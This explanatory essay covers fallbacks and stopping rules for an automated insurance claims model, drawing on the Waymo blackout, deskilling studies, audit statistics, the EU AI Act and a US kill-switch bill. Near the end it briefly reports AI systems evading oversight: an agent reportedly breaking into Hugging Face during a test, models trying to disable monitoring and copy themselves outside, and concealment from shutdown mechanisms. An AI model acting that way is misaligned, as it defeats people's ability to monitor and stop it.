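
| Fallback | Speed | Quality | Cost | Could it share the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Carries the full load soon after the switch | Known from past use, but dated | Low: storage and regular testing | Yes, if the fault is older than the last update or lies in the data feed |
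| Fixed rules | Instant for the cases they cover | Consistent but crude | Moderate: someone has to write them and keep them current | Yes, if they read the same bad data, or if someone copied them from the model's past decisions |
| Second supplier's model | Carries the full load if the contract and testing are already in place | May be as good, with unfamiliar errors | High: a second contract and a second round of testing | Yes, through shared data, prompts or cloud services, or the same underlying model |
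| People | 1,400 claims a day | Good on odd cases if they are in practice | High, and higher if they must be on call | Yes, if they learned the job from the model or work from its scores |
| Safe halt | Immediate | No wrong decisions, because there are no decisions | Cheap for the insurer, expensive for customers | No, but the delay does harm of its own |

The last column is easy to neglect. Suppose the scanning supplier changes its file format, the start date of every policy arrives blank, and the claims model starts refusing valid claims. An earlier version of the model would read the same blanks. A fixed rule that checks whether the policy was in force would also refuse the claims, and a second supplier's model probably would too. A person would see the date, but only if their screen shows the original document rather than the scanned fields.

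If last week's update introduced the fault, however, the earlier version is probably the best choice, because it can take all 4,200 claims immediately. The insurer may not know the cause on the first day, so it is worth preparing two fallbacks that rely on different things, such as an earlier version and people who work from original documents.

The insurer could also combine fallbacks, letting the rules approve small, simple claims and sending everything else to the reserve staff. The staff could keep up only if the rules settled 2,800 claims a day, two-thirds of the total, which is a lot for simple rules. If the rules settled only half, 700 claims a day would still go undecided, a quarter of the shortfall without the rules. The insurer can test the rules with little effort by running them on last month's claims and having experienced staff check a sample of the results. Since the trouble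 in this case is wrongful refusals, it makes sense to let the rules approve claims up to a set amount but never refuse one. The insurer will then pay some claims it shouldn't, but it can estimate that cost in advance.

### How long the queue gets

If *D* claims arrive each day and staff decide *C* of them, the backlog after *T* days without the model is (*D* − *C*) × *T*. If the repaired model then handles all the new claims while staff work only on the backlog, they will clear it in (*D* − *C*) × *T* ÷ *C* days.

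For the insurer, *D* is 4,200 and *C* is 1,400, so 2,800 claims go undecided each day. Ten days without the model leaves a backlog of 28,000, which the same staff need another 20 days to clear, or two days for each day without the model. To avoid any backlog, the insurer would need 120 trained staff, three times as many as it has.

| Reserve staff | Decided each day | Undecided each day | Backlog after ten days | Days to clear it |
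|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 28,000 | 20 |
| 60 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 21,000 | 10 |
| 80 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 14,000 | 5 |
| 120 | 4,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extra staff slow the growth of the queue and then clear it faster. The first 20 extra people cut the clearing time by ten days, while the last 40 save only five. Full cover is therefore hard to justify unless a delay of even a day does serious harm. The repaired model might also be able to clear the backlog in a night, but an insurer that has just found it rejecting valid claims may not want to use it for this.

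An insurer can use the same numbers to work out in advance how long the model can stay off. If the staff take claims in order of arrival, each claim waits twice as long as the time between the start of the outage and its arrival. A claim that arrives at the end of the seventh day waits 14 days. An insurer that has promised every customer a decision within two weeks will therefore break that promise if the model is off for more than a week.

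Ranking claims by urgency seems well worth doing, even though it doesn't shorten the queue. Suppose that 600 of each day's claims are urgent, because a family can't live in its house or a business has had to close. If the staff take claims in order of arrival, an urgent claim from the tenth day waits 20 days, like any other. If they take urgent claims first, they decide all 600 the same day and have time for 800 of the remaining 3,600. The average wait for an ordinary claim rises from 10 days to a little under 12, and the longest wait is still 20 days.

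Handling urgent claims first depends on being able to tell which ones are urgent. If the claims model supplied the urgency score, switching it off removes the ranking too. At one minute a claim, sorting 4,200 claims by hand takes 70 hours a day, which would occupy almost nine of the 40 staff and mean about 300 fewer decisions. A question on the claim form, such as whether the home is habitable, takes much less staff time, although some customers will answer it wrongly. After a large storm, urgent claims alone could exceed 1,400 a day, and the insurer would need a second ranking among them.

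Managers may be tempted to rank claims by ease instead, because doing the simple ones first raises the daily count. Customers with the most complicated losses would then wait longest, and they may well be the ones who need the money most.

### When the fallback is to stop

In automated driving, a minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches, by itself or with a person's help, when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. Stopping is meant to make a crash less likely, and how much it helps depends on where the vehicle stops. It is in little danger on a wide shoulder, but another driver may hit it in a traffic lane, and it may block an ambulance in an intersection. Reaching a safer place means driving a little farther with whatever fault caused the stop, so designers have to weigh the risk of doing that against the risk of stopping somewhere more dangerous.

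Where a vehicle stops matters even more when many stop at once. On December 20, 2025, a failure in the utility PG&E's network cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Three days later, the robotaxi company Waymo described its part in the resulting gridlock in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask for confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and so many requests came in together that a backlog formed. Some of the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars froze mid-ride and that videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

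This is the same problem as the insurer's backlog, but on a much shorter time scale. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. But a large power cut makes many vehicles request confirmation at once, so demand for human help peaks when a slow answer does the most damage. Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Its admission that its vehicles made the congestion worse is easier to believe because the company had little to gain by making it.

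An insurer can also run short of staff to decide claims while its model is still running. Suppose the model normally refers 5% of claims to people because its confidence scores for them are low. That is 210 claims a day, enough work for six staff. After an unusual storm the model might refer 40%, or 1,680 a day, which is more than all 40 reserve staff can decide.

Stopped vehicles can also trap one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society drew attention to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis that Saturday. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which may be difficult if the company's software and remote staff deal with each car separately.

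As the outage went on and city officials urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service in the area. It told its vehicles to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves to avoid obstructing emergency vehicles. This was much better than having the cars freeze in traffic lanes, because the company chose where they stopped and in what order they left.

Waymo mainly responded by giving its vehicles more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised better emergency protocols. Reducing confirmation requests should shorten the queue, and is probably more practical than keeping enough people on call for a citywide blackout. But Waymo introduced the requests as a safety check, so reducing them is safe only if the vehicles judge these intersections well by themselves. Waymo gives no figures on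 that in its account.

Other services have their own version of the parking problem. If a bank's fraud model stops, the bank can hold every payment or let every payment through, and either could cause someone serious trouble. The insurer can halt its system with less disruption by marking claims as pending, telling customers when to expect a decision, and paying a small advance to people who need somewhere to sleep that night.

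### Does the skill survive?

The backlog calculation assumes that each of the 40 reserve staff can still decide 35 claims a day by hand. If years of working alongside the model have slowed them to 25, they will decide only 1,000 a day in total. Ten days with the model off would then leave a backlog of 32,000 claims, which would take them 32 days to clear. They may also make more mistakes, which the formula does not measure.

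Much of the debate about this danger concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out each center's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

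Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

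If the AI caused the fall, three months of part-time use was enough to lower very experienced doctors' detection rate by about a fifth. But the study was observational, so the researchers did not randomly choose which doctors had access to AI, and other things changed at the same time. The centers performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments carried by Science Media Centre Spain that the heavier workload may have lowered detection.

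Zhou (2025) adds several objections in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully correct for. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths, and doctors who hurried would find fewer. The overall detection rate was also low by American standards, so the result may not apply to better-performing clinics.

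Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the procedures done with AI, below their 28.4% rate without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Loss of skill could explain the drop if the tool only partly made up for it, but so could later patients having fewer adenomas or everyone being more rushed.

One common objection to the evidence of skill loss seems weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either the average number of adenomas per procedure or the detection of advanced adenomas. But the average number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which matches the fall in the main measure. The study may have been too small for this drop to be statistically significant. Detection of advanced adenomas did stay level, but they are generally larger and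 harder to miss.

### Newer studies of colonoscopy

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied conditions closer to a fallback, because they took the AI away. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

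This is reassuring, though less so than the headline suggests. The data for the experienced doctors are still just consistent with a fall of about five percentage points. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. That phase lasted for months, so a bad first week would not show in the average, and the first week is when the insurer would need its reserve staff most.

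Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, is well placed to compare them. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their performance, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may be a habit of relying on AI that fades once doctors no longer have it.

An earlier study does not fit that explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one center for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. Like the Polish centers, it kept using the tool throughout, yet detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced improved further. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some loss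 of skill.

The medical evidence as a whole therefore doesn't prove deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes the Polish result as a signal, meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That seems right. The result is a good reason to test whether people have lost skills, but it is too weak to predict how much they will have lost.

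A before-and-after comparison does not measure deskilling directly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives a stricter definition. People have lost skill if, after repeated help from an algorithm, they make worse decisions without it than they would have made had they never received that help. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without that history, so a fair test needs a randomly chosen group that never gets the help.

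The insurer could run such a test by having a few staff work without the model, but it hardly needs the result for planning, because claims will take just as long whether the AI made its staff slow or they were always slow.

### People who never learned the job

Some reserve staff may never have learned the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose an ability they had, from never-skilling, in which AI does the work they would have learned from. It also describes mis-skilling, in which people pick up the system's errors. An insurer that automated its claims five years ago may have hired half of its reserve staff since then. Some of them may have learned what a valid claim looks like from the model's decisions, including its wrongful refusals. If so, they would make the same mistakes when they took over from the model.

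Experiments give some support to the worry that using AI can impair learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better on mathematics practice problems than students who never had it, but worse once it was removed. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. The paper also describes a programming trial in which people with access to AI mastered less of an unfamiliar software library. But *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, though the study included only six doctors.

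*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, may offer the most useful laboratory finding for planning a fallback. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. That gap could exist because weaker solvers ask for help more often. But the helped group's results with the AI were also better than they would achieve without it. The insurer's daily productivity figures are misleading in the same way, because they measure the staff and the model together.

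### An accounting firm that dropped its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is the best account of an organization that lost its automation and had to manage without it. The organization, called AccComp in the paper, is an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 it adopted software that calculated depreciation on fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and produced finished tax reports. The work is fiddly because accounting and tax rules differ, and the differences build up over the years.

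Partly because the software was very reliable, the accountants stopped checking its reports, although they were still legally responsible for them. The software could explain its calculations, but they rarely looked at the explanations. The firm assigned one employee to keep up with the rules and pass them on, and it encouraged the others to attend outside training but didn't require it.

In 2015 managers replaced the firm's accounting systems with a single new one that had no functions for fixed assets. They had not fully realized how much the accountants relied on the old software. The accountants went back to using Excel for this work, and the employee who knew the rules left soon afterwards. Months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match. Nobody had been allocating the differences in depreciation, because the old software had always done it and some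 accountants didn't know it needed doing. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's supplier to trace and correct the errors.

Recovery was slow. The accountants studied old records and the software's manual, attended compulsory training and wrote their own instructions. The researchers saw a clear improvement by mid-2017, about two years after the managers' decision.

For the insurer, the delay before anyone noticed the errors is more worrying than the slow recovery. The accountants kept producing reports, so a manager who counted them would have seen nothing wrong. But the accountants had forgotten that a step existed, not just become slower at it.

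The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, mostly about past events, and nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. Two of those affected had joined the department around when the software arrived, so part of what the researchers call skill erosion was skill they had never learned. Some of the accountants' difficulty must have come from the new system, which gave them more manual work with worse tools. The software was also closer to conventional automation than to a model that learns from data. The account is still convincing on its main point, because the missing step and the resulting errors don't depend on anyone's opinion of their own ability. According to an article in Stuff, the firm's accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial and believed his team had been caught off guard because it had become complacent.

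### Rehearsing the fallback

Mori said in Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Regular practice is the obvious candidate, and even if it doesn't preserve the skill, it will show how much is left.

A drill for the reserve staff needn't delay any customer. On a chosen day, the 40 staff together decide 1,000 of the day's 4,200 new claims by hand, and the model decides the rest. Each person also gets ten test claims, mixed in with the new ones, for which senior staff have already agreed on the right answer. The staff work from original documents, with the model's score and recommendation hidden, so that they practise deciding claims themselves. The test claims should include valid ones that the model has wrongly refused, in case the staff have learned to make the same mistake.

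The drill should cover the whole job, from calling in staff and sorting urgent claims to getting decisions to the letter service and the payments system by whatever route remains when the model is off. Supervisors should also ask a few people to explain how they reached a decision. At AccComp, the head of the unit asked an accountant where the numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant answered that they came from the software's report, a warning sign that counting finished reports would have missed.

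The insurer should set the pass mark beforehand, or any result will look acceptable afterwards. For the claims example, a reasonable one would be:

- The staff decide at least 1,400 claims in the day, test claims included, however long they take to get started.
- They decide every urgent claim the same day.
- Their error rate on the test claims stays below an agreed limit, with a separate and stricter limit for wrongful refusals.
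- A sample of decisions reaches customers as correct letters and payments.

The drill can fail because of absences alone. If three of the 40 staff are ill, the other 37 will decide 1,295 claims at the usual rate, which is too few to pass. The insurer then needs to list more reserve staff or lower the figure in its plan.

With 400 test claims and an error rate around 5%, the measured rate is accurate to within roughly two percentage points, which is good enough to judge the group. But ten claims are far too few to judge one person, so nobody should lose a place on the list over a single drill.

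No study establishes how often to practice. If the Polish finding is right, skills can decline within about three months, so an annual drill would be too rare. A sensible schedule could have each member of the reserve staff decide claims by hand one day a month. With about 20 working days in a month, two people would decide 70 claims by hand each day, less than 2% of the load, and the insurer could regularly compare human decisions with the model's. All 40 could also drill together twice a year, and once a year for a full week, because people who manage 35 claims on one day may not keep it up for the 30 days that a ten-day outage would require. An extra drill is needed when the policy terms change or many new staff join.

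The other fallbacks need testing too. Engineers can run the fixed rules every week on claims the model has already decided. Each month, they can send a sample to the second supplier's model to confirm that the account works and that the supplier will accept the full volume. Given Waymo's experience, the insurer could also test a surge by replaying 1,680 referrals in a single day and measuring how long the last one waits.

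If a drill fails, the insurer should update its plan with the measured numbers immediately and repeat the drill within weeks. If staff each managed 30 claims a day, they would decide 1,200 a day in total, and a ten-day outage would leave a backlog of 30,000 claims that would take 25 days to clear.

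## Deciding when to stop the system and who may do it

A full shutdown leaves 2,800 claims a day undecided, so the insurer shouldn't order one over a handful of mistakes. But it also can't wait until it is certain of the fault. NIST's triggers in MANAGE 2.4, such as risks beyond the organization's tolerance, leave this decision to whoever is on duty when the trouble starts. The insurer can make most of the decision in advance, when nobody is under pressure, and write it down as a rule.

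### A stopping rule

A usable rule has a measured quantity, a limit, a time window, a named person and a default action if that person doesn't respond. A rule for the claims example might look like this:

| Part of the rule | In the claims example |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Wrong decisions that auditors find in a random sample of 200 of the day's decisions |
| Limit | Ten |
| Time window | One working day, with the audit finished by 6 p.m. |
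| Named person | The claims manager on duty, or a named deputy |
| Default action | If neither responds within 30 minutes, software holds all the model's refusals for the reserve staff |

The insurer could instead track complaints or the share of claims the model refuses, which both take less work than an audit. But complaints arrive weeks late, and some customers never complain. The refusal rate is available immediately, but a storm or a new policy can change it when nothing is wrong. An audit measures the errors directly, but if checking a decision takes as long as making one, 200 checks a day will occupy nearly six people.

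The default action matters most at night and on holidays. It should be easy for the insurer to undo, and holding refusals fits well. If the alarm is false, the letters go out a day late, but if it is real, the day's wrongful refusals never reach customers. The same default should apply when no audit result arrives by 6 p.m., because otherwise a day without an audit looks the same as a day without errors.

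Some events are so serious that a single case is enough to stop the system. If the model sends one customer's medical records to another, the manager shouldn't wait for nine more cases. The insurer needs a short list of such events.

### Who may stop it, and who may restart it

Someone close to the system's daily work should have the authority to stop it, mainly because the model keeps making wrong decisions while staff wait for permission. At the figure used below, 126 extra wrong decisions in an eight-hour day, it makes about 16 extra an hour. If the duty manager needs permission from a director who is on a four-hour flight, the model makes 63 extra wrong decisions before the director lands. Stopping the model by mistake for an hour delays 350 claims, a nuisance that the insurer can put right the same week.

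The decision to restart the model after a full shutdown can reasonably be left to more senior people than the decision to stop it, perhaps the head of claims and someone from risk management who isn't responsible for the backlog. The people who run the service have good reason to want the model back because their queue is growing, while the evidence that the fault is gone may come from engineers in another department. There is also more time to decide on a restart than on a stop.

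Under this arrangement, a manager who can stop the model but can't restart it may hesitate to stop it. The insurer can reduce this problem by letting the duty manager lift a partial hold after a false alarm. It can also make clear that nobody will be punished for a stop that followed the rule, because a manager who has seen a colleague blamed for stopping the model has much less authority in practice than the written procedure suggests.

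### What the daily audit catches

Suppose the model normally gets 2% of its decisions wrong. Auditors will then find four errors on average in a sample of 200 decisions. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies by chance, is √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2. An alarm at ten errors is therefore about three standard deviations above the average.

If the error rate rises to 5%, the auditors find ten errors a day on average, and the count reaches the limit on about 55% of days. The chance of an alarm is 79% within two days and 91% within three. The insurer should expect a false alarm about once every 134 days, which is more often than the usual rule of thumb for three standard deviations implies, because small counts have a lopsided distribution.

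The table shows how the same audit performs for faults of different sizes. The fourth column includes the day of the alarm. The last column shows how many claims a full shutdown delays on its first day for each wrong decision it prevents.

| Error rate | Extra wrong decisions a day | Chance of an alarm each day | Average extra wrong decisions before the alarm stops them | Delays per wrong decision prevented |
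|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 42 | 8% | about 520 | 67 |
| 4% | 84 | 28% | about 300 | 33 |
| 5% | 126 | 55% | about 230 | 22 |
| 10% | 336 | over 99% | about 340 | 8 |

The mildest fault does the most damage before anyone notices it. At 3%, the model makes only 42 extra wrong decisions a day, but the audit takes about 12 days on average to detect the fault.

Lowering the limit to eight errors would raise the daily chance of catching a 5% error rate to 79%, but would also produce a false alarm about every 20 days. Doubling the sample to 400, with a limit of 17, gives about the same chance with few false alarms, but needs 11 or 12 auditors. Both options are reasonable, and the choice depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. If a false alarm only holds refusals overnight, the lower limit is probably better.

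These figures depend on the sample being random, errors occurring independently and auditors recognizing every wrong decision. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If auditors miss one error in five, whether or not the system is performing normally, the corresponding limit falls to nine and the audit detects a true 5% error rate on only about 40% of days.

### Weighing wrong decisions against delays

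An alarm is a sign that something is probably wrong, but a full shutdown may not be the right response. At a 5% error rate, the model makes 210 wrong decisions a day instead of 84. A shutdown prevents the 126 extra errors but leaves 2,800 claims undecided, or about 22 for each error prevented. It is therefore justified on the first day if one wrong decision does more harm than about 22 delays.

If the insurer values the inconvenience of a short delay at $20, a one-day shutdown breaks even when a wrong decision does about $440 of harm. Many wrongly refused claims are worth more than that to the customer, so the shutdown looks easy to justify. It would not be if the errors were wrongly approved claims of $200 each.

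The sum depends on several assumptions:

- The reserve staff get 2% of claims wrong, like the healthy model. If they get 4% wrong, a shutdown prevents only 42 wrong decisions, and each must cost more than 67 delays. At 5% the shutdown prevents nothing.
- All wrong decisions cost the same. In practice a wrongful refusal may leave a family without repairs, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money.
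- All delays cost the same. This is more plausible if the staff take urgent claims first.
- The insurer would not have caught the wrong decisions anyway, for instance on appeal.

The phrase "on the first day" matters because delays get longer as the queue grows. Over a stop of *T* days, the backlog rises to 2,800 × *T* claims, and the staff then take another 2*T* days to clear it. The total waiting time is the area of a triangle, ½ × 3*T* × 2,800*T*, or 4,200 × *T*² claim-days (a claim-day is one claim waiting one day). The stop prevents 126 × *T* wrong decisions, so the wait per wrong decision prevented is about 33 × *T* claim-days, which is 33 for a one-day stop and 333 for a ten-day stop.

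A shutdown that was right at first may therefore be wrong a week later, even if the model has not improved. The rule should require someone to repeat the calculation each day, and the insurer should use the first day or two to look for a narrower alternative to the shutdown.

### Stopping only the faulty part

Suppose the auditors sort the errors and find that the whole rise comes from one group of 900 claims a day, such as storm damage to roofs. The insurer can disengage the model from that group alone. The reserve staff can decide 1,400 claims a day, so they can take all 900. This prevents the same 126 extra wrong decisions without leaving any claim undecided that day, so there is no trade-off to calculate. It works only if the staff are as accurate as the model was before its errors rose, and if someone can identify these claims before the model decides them.

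Sorting the audit by group also makes the fault easier to see. An extra 126 errors among 900 claims raise the group's error rate from 2% to 16%. About 43 of the 200 audited decisions come from this group, and they now contain about seven errors instead of the usual one or so. A separate alarm at four errors in the group would go off on about 93% of days, compared with 55% for the overall count. Separate alarms also lead to more false alarms, because each group can set one off by chance. With five groups of similar size, the insurer should expect a false alarm about every 20 days.

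The manager may also pick the wrong group. If the fault is in another group of 900, the 3,300 claims that remain with the model will have an error rate of nearly 6%. A fresh sample of 200 from those claims would reach the limit of ten errors on nearly three days in four. So the insurer should keep auditing after a partial stop, and treat a second alarm as a reason to shut down the whole model.

### How many organizations are ready?

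Survey evidence suggests that few organizations have tested anything like this. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and governance, surveyed more than 3,400 people in those fields for its 2026 AI Pulse Poll. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. According to an earlier ISACA release of the same results, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer.

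The situation in Europe looks similar. SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) reports that 59% of 681 European respondents did not know how quickly their organization could stop an AI system, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour.

In ISACA's *The AI security gap*, only 12% of respondents said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding its AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed. Even if all of that 39% worked at organizations with a regularly tested process, the total would be only 51%.

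These numbers warrant caution. They count individual people, and a privacy specialist may not know a figure that engineers at the same organization know well. The 32% gave estimates that were not checked against a timed shutdown. ISACA also sells training and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, so it benefits when organizations feel unprepared. Still, the respondents work in the fields that would respond to an incident, and if they don't know who can stop the system, it may take a while to find out during one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* attributes part of the problem to confusion over who is responsible for AI applications at work.

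ISACA reports that the share of organizations with a formal AI policy rose from 28% in 2025 to 38%. It gives no 2025 figure for stopping AI systems, so it is unclear whether organizations have become better at that.

### Duties to stop under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, includes legal versions of several parts of the stopping rule, but they apply only to high-risk systems. This category covers certain sensitive uses and AI in some regulated products.

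The first duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to override its output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no time limit for the halt. Under a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systems should also, where appropriate, help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. Displaying the audit count beside its limit would be a simple way to do that.

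The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. Banks and insurers can meet the related duty to monitor by following the governance rules in financial services law. That exception mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend use seems to remain.

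The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A system can break the Act without harming anyone, for example through missing documentation, so a provider may have to act even when its customers have noticed no problem.

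None of these three duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set these dates:

- **December 2, 2027**, for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who receives public benefits
- **August 2, 2028**, for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I
- **August 2, 2030**, as the final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones

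Other high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This is a large gap, since the oldest systems often most need a way to be stopped. Technical detail is also missing. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the only harmonized standard for high-risk systems published by then covers quality management.

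The claims model would probably fall outside these rules. The insurance entry in Annex III, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and the claims model does neither. The rules would cover a public agency that used a similar model to decide benefit claims. The insurer could still borrow the wording of Article 26 for its own procedures with little effort.

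For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission may request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to its *Article 93*. The article has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. An organization that builds on such a model could lose it because of a decision unrelated to its own use.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced on July 23, 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the government power to order a shutdown. It would cover AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, but only if the company offers the technology to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department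 of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The insurer falls well outside them, but a supplier of the model it builds on might be covered.

Under rules due within 90 days of enactment, a covered company would have to be able to do four things: stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Any of these events counts:

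- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

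If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that such an incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department then verifies compliance by inspection or other means.

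The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties run to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. Requiring the company to obey while it waits for an answer risks a wrongful stop in order to avoid a delayed one, which would be the greater danger. That is sensible for a system that is out of control, but it would be hard on a hospital or bank that relied on the model during those five days.

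Supporters have described the power more broadly than the bill's text supports. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the government could act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. Under the bill, the government could issue an order only after an incident. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because concealment and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody has been hurt.

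The bill may also fail to cover the event that prompted it. Two days before its introduction, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only technology that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The test arguably stopped being structured once the agent left its controlled environment, since the bill's definition of red-teaming (adversarial testing) requires one. Even so, the model may fall outside the bill because nobody outside OpenAI was using it.

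The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends; otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in January. His party will then control both chambers, but President Trump promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, according to Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Giella also calls AI one of the few areas with bipartisan support. In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy has a separate kill switch bill, which in September had no timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

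### One emergency stop or several smaller ones?

The main argument for a single emergency stop is that the duty manager can use it without finding the fault, choosing among six controls or remembering which one covers storm claims. Engineers also have only one mechanism to test. A single stop also gives a system fewer ways to work around a restriction. An AI agent that has lost one set of credentials may still hold another. In Lieu's announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute notes that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. In the same announcement, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial argument for the bill, comparing it to the brakes that allow cars to go fast.

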